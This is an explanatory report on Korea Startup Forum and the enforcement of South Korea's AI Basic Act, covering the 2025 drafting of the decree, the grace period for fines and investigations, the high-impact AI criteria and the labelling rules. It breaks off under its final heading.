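# Korea Startup Forum and the Enforcement of South Korea's AI Basic Act

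## The startup association, the law and the decree

Korea Startup Forum is South Korea's largest association of startups, with about 3,000 member companies in 2026. Koreans usually shorten its name to Kospo. The AI Basic Act is the country's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Between those dates, the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) wrote the enforcement decree, a government regulation that sets the thresholds, procedures and exceptions the Act leaves open.

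While the ministry was drafting the decree, industry groups pressed it to delay penalties and narrow the duties. The Forum represents more startups than any other body, but the public record shows that it played a much smaller part in that campaign than its size would suggest. Startup Alliance, a separate organisation with a similar name, made many of the public statements that a casual newspaper reader might attribute to the Forum.

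### Korea Startup Forum

About 50 startups founded the Forum in September 2016. After a dispute over Callbus, a late-night bus-sharing app, they wanted a body that could respond to regulators, according to Financial News' *"If TADA Had Succeeded"... Korea Startup Forum Looks Back on 10 Years* (2026). The first chair was Kim Bong-jin, founder of Woowa Brothers, which runs the food-delivery app Baedal Minjok.

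The Forum became a legal corporation in 2018 with 230 member companies. When it passed 2,000 members, 1,947 of them were startups, according to Donghyun Choi in *Kospo Surpasses 2,000 Member Companies Six Years After Launch*. The other 53 were "special members", including Naver, Kakao, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, which are among the companies with the most at stake in AI regulation. Membership had reached about 2,500 by February 2025.

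Han Sangwoo, chief executive of Wizdom, chaired the Forum throughout 2025. Delegates elected him in February 2024 for a two-year term, and The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Startup Forum Elects Han Sang-woo as New Chairman* lists six new committees introduced with his appointment. Koo Tae-eon, head of Tech & Law Ventures, took charge of the committee on policy and institutions. A year later, The Asia Business Daily's *Kospo Establishes AI Industry Council... Boosting New Industries* (2025) reported that the Forum had announced plans for an AI industry council and put Choi Jiyeong (spelled Choi Jiyoung in the paper) in charge of its Global Growth Center. Choi had previously led projects such as the startup festival COMEUP. Choi was speaking as the Forum's executive director by January 2026 and as its chief executive by September. Han's term ended in February 2026, when delegates unanimously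 chose the only candidate, Kim Jaewon, chief executive of the technology company Elice Group, as fifth chair.

The Forum usually lobbies on many issues. It publishes policy programmes, proposes changes to rules that block new businesses, and runs events that bring founders and officials together. The government added parts of one policy report, *A Country Good for Startups*, to its list of national tasks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2000 Startups Join Forces to "Improve Regulations to Enable Full Potential"*.

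The Forum's leaders still cite the case of Tada, a ride-hailing service that used rental cars. Tada came into conflict with the taxi industry and suspended its core service after the Assembly amended the relevant laws in 2020. Park Jaeuk, who runs Tada's parent business and was the Forum's third chair, concludes from the case that the law should permit everything it does not expressly forbid, and that legislators should write rules only once they can see what an innovation does. A general AI law with duties fixed in advance conflicts with that view. Park's argument is about how to regulate in general, though, and other groups did more than the Forum to publicly contest the draft decree clause by clause.

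Startup Alliance, one of those groups, is a startup support organisation that Donghyun Choi lists among the Forum's special members, along with venture funds and foundations. But it has its own chief executive, Lim Jungwook, and runs its own surveys and debates. It held a policy debate on the Act at the National Assembly with the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga and the Korea Venture Startup Association; Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era'* does not name the Forum among the hosts. Startup Alliance's demands are therefore not evidence of what the Forum wanted, even though many Forum members probably agreed with them.

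### The Act in outline

Most of the Act concerns promoting AI. The official list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes provisions on training data, data centres, AI clusters, special support for small and medium enterprises and help for new businesses. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper by Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports that lawmakers put the promotional share at 80 to 90%. The part that worried startups is short. Articles 31 to 36 contain the main duties on companies, Article 40 lets the ministry investigate, and Article 43 provides for fines.

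Those duties fall on "AI business operators", which under the Act include both developers, who build and supply AI, and deployers, who use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our company must draw an 'AI map'"), gives the example of an online shop that becomes a deployer by connecting an outside company's language model to its customer-service chatbot. A company does not become a deployer merely because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

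According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Act does not regulate users, meaning people who only receive an AI product or service. One company can hold several roles at once. In Shin & Kim's example, a business that develops its own generative AI and sells loan screening is both developer and deployer, and has the duties for both generative and high-impact AI. The deployer category matters most for startups because building a service on another company's model is far cheaper than training one.

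IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, divides the obligations into three tracks:

- **Transparency (Article 31).** Operators that offer generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. They must also mark what generative AI produces.
- **Safety of very large models (Article 32).** Developers of the most powerful systems must manage risk. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic that goes into training. (Seungmin Helen Lee describes it as a speed per second, which is a different quantity.) Training on that scale is out of reach for nearly all startups.
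- **High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35).** Operators carry heavier duties, including risk management and user protection, when their systems may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, energy or lending.

A startup that offers a chatbot or an image generator would normally have to follow only the transparency rules. One that screens loan applicants or reads medical scans also has to work out whether the high-impact rules apply, and much of the anxiety in 2025 came from firms that could not tell.

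They could not tell because the Act left the answer to the decree. IAPP found "scant detail" in the statute on the scope of the obligations and which company in a supply chain bears each one. Ko, Mok and Kim, lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko, also noted that the Act delegates many of the technical details. This is a normal way to legislate in South Korea. The Assembly sets a duty in statute, and the government sets the numbers and procedures by presidential decree, which it can revise without another vote. That flexibility is appealing for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but for most of 2025 companies knew that duties were coming without knowing how much computing made a model "large", which systems would count as high-impact, or when they could leave out a label.

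### How the decree took shape

The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced that the Act would take effect after a year's preparation. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. The ministry first aimed to publish a draft decree by the end of June but missed that date.

In April, during the delay, officials met small firms and startups to discuss the decree and reportedly told them that it might include exceptions to the ministry's power to investigate. Participants replied that a promise of exceptions was worth little without criteria, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

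The ministry presented the first draft, which had 34 provisions, to the presidential National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, a ministry official told the press that a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts had worked on the rules and gathered opinions in 74 meetings, and promised "only the minimum necessary regulations". The number of meetings is evidence that industry had access, but not of who attended or whose arguments changed the text.

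At that point the ministry planned to open the formal comment period in October, but this date also slipped, to 12 November. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, the formal draft included a promise of at least one year without fines, and the public had 40 days, until 22 December, to comment on it. The Act and the decree took effect together on 22 January 2026.

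Nearly thirteen months passed between the vote and the start date, but companies had the formal draft for only the last ten weeks. The comment period ended just a month before the duties began to apply. Companies could either design their labels and assess their products early and risk having to redo the work, or wait for the final wording and have almost no time left.

### The Forum's record on the Act

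No written opinion from the Forum on the decree seems to be public. Searches for its Korean names, 코리아스타트업포럼 and 코스포, together with the words for "written opinion" (의견서) and "enforcement decree" (시행령), found no submission from 2025. This is only weak evidence that the Forum stayed silent, since it may have written to the ministry privately and its members may well have sat in some of the 74 meetings.

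Other organisations' involvement is better documented. On 25 February 2025 a committee of the National Assembly held a hearing on AI at which industry asked for a grace period of two to three years. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* lists Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, among those who attended. The Forum held its general assembly in Gangnam the same day, and the published account covers the planned AI council but not the Act. Reports of the ministry's April meeting with startups do not name the speakers, so a Forum representative may or may not have been among them.

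The Forum contrasts most sharply with the Business Software Alliance, which represents global software companies. The Alliance sent the ministry one opinion in October 2025 and another on the last day of the comment period. It published the second as *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025) ("Opinion on the draft enforcement decree of the AI Basic Act"). Anyone can compare that document with the decree, which is not possible for the Forum.

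The earliest documented statement on the Act by a Forum officer dates from 6 January 2026, when Choi Jiyeong took part in a National Assembly roundtable on transparency and accountability under the Act. Startup Alliance and Hwang Jeonga, a lawmaker of the governing Democratic Party, organised the event. The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reports Choi as saying that startups are often at the forefront of change but frequently lack the staff and resources to respond when regulation shifts. Choi also said that the Act needed "reasonable systems, clear standards and interpretations, and support infrastructure that reduces compliance costs" to work in practice.

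The remarks came fifteen days after the comment period had closed, so they were not part of the 2025 campaign over the draft. They were also mild. As reported, Choi asked for clarity and help with costs, not for a postponement, an exemption for small firms or the removal of any article. The ministry could meet these requests through guidelines and advice without changing the decree.

Two founders who spoke that day went further. Jung Jieun, chief executive of Kodit, called it excessive to hold AI businesses responsible when users alter or remove watermarks. Lee Hoyoung, who runs Toonsquare, complained that the boundaries between users, service providers and developers were unclear. Startup Alliance hosted the event, and the report does not attribute the founders' views to the Forum. Hwang conceded that concerns remained and promised improvements after the Act took effect.

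Since then the Forum has talked about AI mostly as a market. Around the time the Act took effect, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Startup Forum Elects Kim Jaewon of Alice Group* (2026) reported that the Forum's board planned a standing framework for cooperation with the government and the National Assembly. But the message at a Forum event in June 2026, under Kim Jaewon's leadership, was that the state should become the first customer of AI startups, according to the headline of Edaily's *"정부가 AI 스타트업 첫 고객 돼야"...스타트업계, 정부 역할 주문* (2026). Kim and his predecessors repeated the call for public purchasing at the tenth-anniversary event in September and also called for deregulation in general. Financial News' account of that event does not mention the AI Basic Act.

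### The Startup Alliance survey

The best-known number in the debate also comes from Startup Alliance, which surveyed 101 South Korean AI companies about their awareness of the Act and their preparations for it. About 2% had a plan for complying. Seungmin Helen Lee dates the survey to December 2025. The results were out by December 14, when Financial News published a chart of them with *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), an editorial that urged caution in regulating.

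Press accounts word the finding differently. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reports that 2% of AI startups had "response plans", while the same newspaper's report on the January roundtable says 2% described themselves as prepared. Seungmin Helen Lee writes that 98% did not feel ready. These claims are not equivalent, because a small company may feel relaxed about a labelling rule without having a written plan, or have a plan and still feel far from ready.

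The sample is also small, and 2% of 101 companies is only two companies. Even if Startup Alliance had drawn the 101 at random from all South Korean AI startups, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. The press accounts include no explanation of how it chose the companies, and firms that worry about a law are probably more willing to answer questions about it. Startup Alliance was also campaigning on the Act at the time. Its figures shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but seeing the questionnaire would help in judging them.

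The survey's timing matters more than any of this, because the companies answered before the decree was final, when a finished compliance plan would have rested partly on guesswork. Low readiness in December 2025 is therefore quite believable, and even a much larger error in the sample would leave most firms without a plan. But the headline figure does not separate companies that faced heavy duties from those that needed little more than an on-screen notice, and it cannot establish how much compliance would cost once the rules were settled.

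The evidence on the burden of compliance is mainly anecdotal. *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes the only policy employee at a startup in its Series B round, a fairly advanced stage of venture funding. He had to read 420 pages of subordinate rules and guidelines and could do almost nothing else. He thought his company was relatively well off because it had someone to read them.

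## Fines, investigations and the grace period

The largest fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about US$20,000. In 2025 many startups worried more about the science ministry's power to investigate them than about a fine of that size. The grace period the ministry announced in November 2025 covered only fines, but by February 2026 the ministry had extended it to investigations.

### From complaint to fine

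Article 40 of the Act gives the ministry power to investigate. According to Shin & Kim, the minister can open a fact-finding investigation after learning of a breach, suspecting one, or receiving a report or complaint. The power covers the labelling duty, the safety duty for very large models and the duties for high-impact AI. Officials can visit a company's premises and examine its ledgers and documents.

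If officials find a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won under Article 43, according to *The Basic AI Act*, Venture Square's guide for startups.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists two breaches for which the ministry can fine a company without first issuing a corrective order: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. For unlabelled output and breaches of the high-impact duties, the ministry must issue an order first. The rule on representatives applies only to foreign companies, so on this reading a South Korean startup risks an immediate fine only for failing to give advance notice. The advance notice and labelling duties are both in Article 31 and are easy to confuse, but a startup that forgets a label can avoid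 a fine by adding it when ordered to.

The law firm Cooley (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists refusing a government inspection among the breaches that lead to a fine, but Shin & Kim do not. A company would be unwise to assume that it can refuse an inspection without being fined.

### Three requests for relief

Some of the people who asked for a "grace period" in 2025 wanted to postpone the duties, which would have kept unlabelled AI images lawful for a few more years. Others accepted the duties but wanted to postpone the fines. Startups also wanted limits on investigations, because answering one takes time even if the company has done nothing wrong. No published account attributes any of these requests to Korea Startup Forum by name.

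The Korea Internet Corporations Association made the clearest request to postpone the duties. At the National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, its chairman, Park Seong-ho, proposed bringing in the promotional provisions first and phasing in the regulatory ones after about two to three years. Park argued that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that starting with the regulation could burden the whole industry. On investigations, he asked only that the ministry, which had already said it would use the power as little as possible, take care not to infringe companies' rights. The underlying fear, according to the Asia Business Daily, was that a competitor's false report could bring officials to a company's premises.

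Startups objected to investigations more bluntly when they met the ministry in April. According to The Asia Business Daily, one unnamed representative said that a malicious complaint would force a startup to divert staff it could not spare. Large corporations have legal departments to handle this, the representative said, but "this process alone could destroy a startup in an instant". The newspaper's account does not mention a request for a delay of any particular length.

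Hwang Jeonga, the governing-party lawmaker who later held the January roundtable with Startup Alliance, seems to have sought the longest delay specifically for startups. At a parliamentary audit on 29 October 2025, Hwang asked for about three years without investigations or fines for ventures and startups. The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reports that Hwang cited the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, on the risk that South Korea's rules would damage the country's competitiveness.

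Hwang also suggested giving companies time to correct a breach before the ministry fined them. The Act already works roughly this way for labels, since the order comes before the fine. The proposal would have made more difference to a company that had left out the advance notice.

### How the ministry answered

In April, the ministry hinted that the decree might allow exceptions to investigations. Its draft of 8 September 2025 added a grace period for fines. Kyoungsic Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min, a privacy specialist, calls the period "multi-year" but also writes that the ministry had not yet fixed its length. The ministry had therefore accepted the principle of delaying fines seven weeks before Hwang asked for three years, but it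 had not settled how long the delay would last or whether it would cover investigations.

At the October audit, Bae Kyunghoon, the science minister and a vice prime minister, acknowledged that AI startups felt significant pressure over investigations. Bae said the ministry was considering a grace period for investigations and a grace period of more than one year for fines.

In its press release of 12 November, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT made a firm promise only about fines. It would impose none for at least one year, but was still gathering opinions on the exact length and method of the grace period. It would run a support centre during that time and planned to seek a budget to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments.

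The November draft decree offered two exceptions to investigations, which was narrower relief than a delay. Under its Article 31 (unrelated to the Act's Article 31 on transparency), the ministry could decline to investigate when it already had enough evidence or when someone had complained for an improper purpose. The first exception spares a company the visit, but the ministry can still go straight to an order. The second addresses the startups' fear of malicious complaints, but an official still has to judge the complainant's motive, and the press release gives no test for doing so.

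The ministry did not postpone the duties. Choonsik Yoo reported for the news service MLex that the ministry had kept the other regulatory provisions "in defiance of requests from the industry" (*South Korea unveils draft AI decree*, 2025). On 24 December, two days after public comment closed, the ministry said it would finalise the decree without major amendments. It rejected calls to suspend the duties and promised to enforce them flexibly, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025).

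The grace period was expanded to cover investigations at some point between the November announcement and 11 February 2026. Shin & Kim's note of that date describes a grace period of at least one year for fact-finding investigations, corrective orders and fines. This gave startups considerably more protection from investigations than the November draft had offered. The guaranteed minimum grace period for fines was a third of what Hwang had wanted, though the ministry left itself the option to extend it.

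According to Shin & Kim, the ministry will still investigate during the grace period in very exceptional circumstances, such as cases involving loss of life or human rights violations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, applies the same exception to fines. The two versions therefore differ on whether the ministry could fine a company during the grace period after a fatal accident. The phrase "such as" also leaves room for other kinds of serious harm.

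The grace period appears to be a ministry policy on how it will use its powers, not a rule in the Act or the decree. The ministry's November summary of the decree lists grounds for declining to investigate but no provision suspending fines. Articles 40 and 43 are still in the Act. The ministry could therefore end or extend the grace period without a vote in the Assembly. Its November announcement leaves open whether it could later fine a company for conduct during the grace period.

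### An unlabelled picture

Suppose a startup with ten employees runs an app that generates pictures from written prompts. The opening screen displays a notice that the app uses generative AI, which meets the advance notice requirement. But the pictures carry no label of any kind, and a competitor complains to the ministry.

| Step | Ordinary enforcement | During the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The competitor can report the startup. | The competitor can still report it. |
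| Investigation | Officials can demand documents and visit the office. | Officials generally stay away unless the case involves serious harm. |
| Corrective order | The ministry can order the startup to label its pictures. | The ministry generally issues no order. |
| Fine | The ministry can fine the startup up to 30 million won if it ignores the order. | The ministry generally imposes no fine. |
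| Duty to label | The duty applies. | The duty applies. |

Under ordinary enforcement, the ministry might not need to investigate, because one unlabelled picture from the app could be enough evidence. The ministry would order the startup to add labels, and if the startup did so, the case would end without a fine.

Delaying fines therefore does little for this startup unless it intends to defy the ministry. The delay of investigations and orders helps it by saving its ten employees from spending time on the competitor's complaint. The delay of fines would directly protect a startup that had labelled its pictures but forgotten the notice on the opening screen, because the ministry could fine that startup without first issuing an order.

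The startup is still breaking the law during the grace period. An investor or corporate customer who checks its compliance will find the missing label, and other laws still apply, including the Personal Information Protection Act, which has its own enforcement agency. The startup could also fall under the exception for serious harm. If people used the app to make sexual images of real women, the ministry could treat the case as a human rights violation and investigate immediately.

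### Objections to the delay

The companies objected that the November plan suspended fines for a year but still let any complaint start an investigation, which could take up weeks of a startup's time even if a fine was never likely. This was a good argument in November, but it is much weaker now that the ministry has deferred investigations too. It will become strong again when the grace period ends, because the investigative power in Article 40 is unchanged and startups will then have to rely on the decree's exception for improper complaints.

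Civil society groups, by contrast, considered the regulation "virtually non-existent", Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, an article for the newspaper Hankyung. Their three main complaints were that fines were delayed, that the draft defined high-impact AI too narrowly, and that organisations which only use AI, such as hospitals and banks, had no duties. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, added that the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI while the South Korean Act bans none.

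Min similarly argues that the delay removes the immediate threat of punishment, and that the maximum fine is too small to deter much even after the ministry starts imposing fines.

The size of the fine is a more serious problem than the grace period, because the grace period will eventually end but the ceiling will remain. The maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003% of annual revenue for a foreign company with revenue of one trillion won, which is large enough to need a domestic representative. It is 10% for a startup with revenue of 300 million won. A flat ceiling hurts small companies most, which is a reason to give startups extra time, as Hwang proposed. There is less reason to give the largest companies the same time, but the ministry's announcement did not distinguish between them.

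The ministry defended the grace period by saying that companies needed time to prepare. That is fair, since they had only ten weeks with the formal draft before the Act took effect, but it justifies a limited delay better than an open-ended one. The exception for serious harm does not fully answer the critics either, because an investigation that begins after a death cannot prevent it.

The Act's duties are in force and the ministry kept its power to act in grave cases, so "virtually non-existent" is still an exaggeration as a description of the whole Act. But the critics are close to right about ordinary breaches in the first year, such as the unlabelled picture.

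### The first year

On 28 January 2026, six days after the Act took effect, Korea Startup Forum hosted a briefing with the science ministry and the Ministry of SMEs and Startups at Tipstown S1, a startup venue in Seoul. They organised it in response to startups' concerns about the burden of the Act. More than 200 executives and employees of AI startups attended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Promotion Over Regulation"... Government Engages Startups*.

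Science ministry officials explained the main provisions, and Jo Junghui, managing partner of the law firm Decode, presented ways for startups to respond. Public agencies used much of the remaining programme to describe a scheme that helps startups test their technology with large companies, a research funding programme, and a planned centre for legal, accounting and management advice.

Lee Jinsu, the science ministry's director general for AI policy planning, told the audience that the Act was about promoting the industry and repeated the promise of a grace period of "at least one year". Cho Kyungwon, Lee's counterpart for startup policy at the SME ministry, conceded that startups that had to comply immediately might feel burdened. The published account quotes nobody from the Forum. The event shows that the Forum helped the government explain the Act to startups, but not that it asked for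 the grace period or helped shape it.

Since then, guidance has taken the place of enforcement. Jo Byeori (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("'Gaps in interpretation' throughout the AI Basic Act") that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September. Of these, 212 were about the transparency duties and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact. Evidently, companies are trying to work out what the Act requires even without the threat of a fine, and after eight months many still could not tell from the published guidelines.

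There appears to be no public report of an investigation, a corrective order or a fine under the Act. The ministry may have handled some cases privately, but a formal investigation during the grace period would imply a serious incident, and the press is unlikely to have missed one.

The ministry does not seem to have set an end date for the grace period or announced an extension. On 29 October 2026 the newspaper Busan Ilbo still described the period as lasting at least one year. That promised minimum runs out on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and the grace period could last longer. Cooley gives it as one year, which could lead a reader to expect fines from that date.

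The Assembly has not decided whether to extend the grace period. The news agency Newspim reported that an amendment passed in October 2026 deals with access to training data. Lawmakers had proposed nine other amendments between 22 June and 3 August. Ahn Sejun (2026) describes amendments in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labels"), but none of those would extend the grace period. ZDNet Korea reported that a working group began drafting a broader reform in September, so the first year could easily end before the Assembly votes on it.

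Some detailed rules are also not yet final. The ministry published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact AI operators in March 2026 and another on the safety of very large models in July, but had adopted neither by 29 October. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, wants the ministry to finish both quickly so that its members know what to prepare. The Business Software Alliance asked the ministry in August to delay the safety notice until the reform of the Act is complete.

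If the ministry resumed ordinary enforcement in January 2027 without these notices, it could end up ordering companies to meet duties whose details it had not settled. That is a good reason to extend the grace period for high-impact AI and very large models, but it hardly applies to the startup with the unlabelled pictures, which already has guidelines to follow.

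## High-impact AI, labels and domestic representatives

In December 2025 the ministry said it would make no major changes to the draft decree, but it met some of the startups' objections in its guidelines on how it interprets the Act. The guidelines narrowed the high-impact category considerably and made labelling more flexible. They do not bind the courts, as the law professor Sangchul Park (2026) points out in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, so a company that relies on them takes some risk.

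### Which systems count as high-impact

An AI system is high-impact if it operates in an area listed in the Act and is likely to significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to pose a risk to them. The Act names ten areas. The government can add others by decree, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

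Startup Alliance objected to this definition before the ministry had published a draft decree. It listed the unclear meaning of "high-impact" first among five concerns, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on Key Issues of AI Basic Act*. In January 2026 Choi Seongjin, chief executive of the Startup Growth Research Institute, complained that the rules still lacked clear criteria and procedures. The statute was indeed unclear. "Loan review", for example, could cover both a program that sorts application forms and one that rejects applicants.

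The ministry responded with a guideline that sets criteria for each area. The table follows Park's summary of it.

| Area in the Act | What the guideline covers |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water | Fully automated water supply |
| Health care services | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices | The highest-risk class |
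| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Certain uses |
| Judgements with a significant effect on individual rights, such as hiring and loan review | Fully automated hiring, and certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Highly automated cars, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain facilities and systems |
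| Public bodies' decisions, such as eligibility for services | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and costs |
| Student assessment up to secondary school | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

In many of these areas, whether a system is high-impact depends largely on whether a person really controls the decision. If someone with the proper authority examines the system's output and makes the final decision, the system is generally not high-impact, according to Andrew Eichen's IAPP article *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. If that person approves whatever the system produces, it is more likely to qualify. For decisions about individuals, companies must also consider whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights and whether the person could recover from the harm.

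Some of the criteria are vague enough that two careful lawyers could easily disagree about them. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), companies also had to consider a system's benefits and its "social acceptability" under the draft guideline of autumn 2025.

The decree adds exemptions for digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships. Companies in these fields are exempt from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. According to Park, the ministry said in January 2026 that few systems other than highly automated cars currently counted as high-impact.

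If the ministry is right, many startups may be more cautious than they need to be, and some are probably preparing for duties they will never have. Jung Jooyeon, a senior expert at Startup Alliance, told The Asia Business Daily that startups increasingly treat their technology as high-impact from the development stage because they fear that the Act could later put them out of business.

The guidelines could have reassured them but were hard to use. They were part of the 420 pages that one startup's policy employee had complained about, and the final versions came out only the day before the Act took effect. But law firms had been explaining the drafts since at least early October 2025, so companies with good advice had more than a day's warning.

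### A startup that scores loan applicants

Suppose a lender buys a startup's software to score loan applicants based on their financial history. Loan review is on the Act's list, so the software meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how the lender uses the scores.

Loan-scoring software is probably high-impact if the lender automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff, and probably not if a loan officer reads the whole file and is free to disregard the score. It is harder to classify when an officer approves hundreds of scores a day without looking at the files. The guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated, but its loan category includes reviews that AI significantly affects, so the software might count as high-impact even if an officer signs off on each decision.

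The startup must assess the software and document its reasoning before launch, even though the answer depends on how the lender's staff later use it. It could require human review in the contract. Financial regulation also encourages such a review. Guidelines in force since 22 June 2026 make employees responsible for final decisions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026). But an employee can be responsible for a decision without examining it.

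If the software is high-impact, Article 34 requires the startup to:

- run a risk management plan;
- explain the results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- run a plan for protecting users;
- assign people to supervise the system;
- keep documents that show it has done all this.

The startup must keep the documents for five years, according to Shin & Kim. It must also publish the main points of its plans and the supervisor's contact details on its website or at its premises, though it can leave out trade secrets. Eichen writes that under the ministry's guidelines, the people who oversee risk should be independent of the development team. A company of ten people might have to hire someone to meet this standard.

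Under Article 35, operators must also try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. They face no penalty for skipping the assessment, but public agencies must give priority consideration to assessed products. A startup that hopes to sell to the government therefore has a commercial reason to do one.

The guidelines divide the work between the developer and the service provider. For example, the developer documents the training data and builds an emergency stop, while the service provider handles complaints and explains results to users. A service provider that has not materially changed the system can adopt the developer's measures on risk, explanation and user protection, but it still has to supervise the system and keep its own records.

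This concession is less useful than it looks for startups that build on other companies' models. Eichen notes that a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer, so it takes on both sets of duties. This would apply to the loan startup even if it had not trained the underlying model.

Using a similar example about hiring software, Park explains that the ministry's guideline treats a company that uses AI in its own business as a "user". On that reading, the lender has no duties under the Act, and the startup has to protect the lender. The loan applicant is not a user, and only the voluntary impact assessment is clearly meant for people in that position. Some of the guidelines recommend considering such people elsewhere, which Park thinks adds to the confusion.

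Park argues that this places heavy duties on small companies for the benefit of customers with more bargaining power. Park sat on the presidential AI committee that called for these provisions to change and is therefore not a neutral observer, but the argument is persuasive. Unlike a rejected applicant, a lender has a contract with the startup and can use it to protect itself.

Park also thinks the Act's wording fits the lender better than the startup, since the lender is the one using AI to provide a service. If a court agreed, the lender would have its own duties.

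### Asking the ministry to confirm

A company that has reviewed its system under Article 33 and is still unsure whether the system is high-impact can ask the science minister to confirm. It must submit supporting documents, such as an overview of the service. The minister can set up a specialised committee for advice.

According to Eichen, the minister's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. If the loan startup received a favourable answer, the ministry would be unlikely to contradict it later, but a judge still could.

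Some startups may be reluctant to make a formal request to the ministry. One representative told The Asia Business Daily that having a support channel and actually submitting materials to it were "completely different matters", and that this was harder for smaller companies. The representative was talking about the ministry's help desk, but a formal request also involves handing over documents. Their reluctance would be understandable, since the ministry also enforces the Act.

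The high-impact criteria were still in dispute in July 2026, when Edaily reviewed the Act's first six months. Some lawmakers want to widen the high-impact category. A bill from Jeon Jongdeok of the Progressive Party would add AI that heavily influences job placement, work allocation or personnel management, according to Ahn.

The Federation of Korean Industries wants clearer limits. The 19 proposals it announced on 29 October include an explicit exemption for AI that predicts a drug's toxicity before clinical trials, Busan Ilbo reported. The Federation also wants a company that turns a general-purpose tool into a high-impact one to be responsible for managing the risk. That would protect the tool's supplier but not the loan startup, because the startup would be the company that had changed the tool's purpose.

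Startups might gain more from the Federation's proposal on documents. At present, developers only have to make an effort to give service providers the information they need. The Federation would require developers to give service providers their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection instead of publishing them. A startup that depends on a much larger company's model has few other ways to get that information.

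### Notices, labels and deepfakes

Besides requiring advance notice and the marking of generated output, Article 31 sets a stricter rule for deepfakes, the guidelines' term for AI-generated sounds, images and videos that are hard to distinguish from real ones. Users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made them. In its 2025 report, Startup Alliance objected that the labelling duty was too broad and might restrict the use of new technology.

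The startup behind the picture app discussed earlier can give the advance notice on the app's screen, in its terms of service or in a manual. A company can leave out notices or labels if the use of AI is already apparent, for instance from the product's name, or if it uses the AI only for internal work.

While a picture stays inside the app, a logo or a notice on the screen is enough. Once a user can download or share it, the picture itself needs a mark. The startup can use a visible label or an invisible mark that software can read, such as metadata.

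A startup that labels an ordinary picture with a machine-readable mark must also give at least one notice in text or speech. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* and Eichen both describe this combination. Park reports that the chair of the Assembly's science committee told the ministry to add the notice. Park considers it unjustified because users already know they are dealing with AI.

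A realistic fake, such as a photograph of an accident that never happened, must have a label that people can recognise, not just a machine-readable mark. A realistic video must display a logo throughout, according to Eichen. Artistic works can have a less intrusive notice if a prominent one would spoil them.

The ministry said it organised the guideline around real products because companies found the Act and decree hard to apply on their own. The looser rule for output that stays inside a service is a real concession, particularly for chatbots and games. A game company, for example, can put a notice on the login screen instead of marking every image.

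People who use AI as a tool for work or creative projects have no labelling duty. This partly answers the Financial News editorial of December 2025, which warned that creators who had worked through the night would see their work tagged as AI-generated. A cartoonist, for example, does not have to label a drawing, but the company that supplies the generative software must mark the files the software exports, so the drawing may have a mark anyway.

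### Edited work and removed marks

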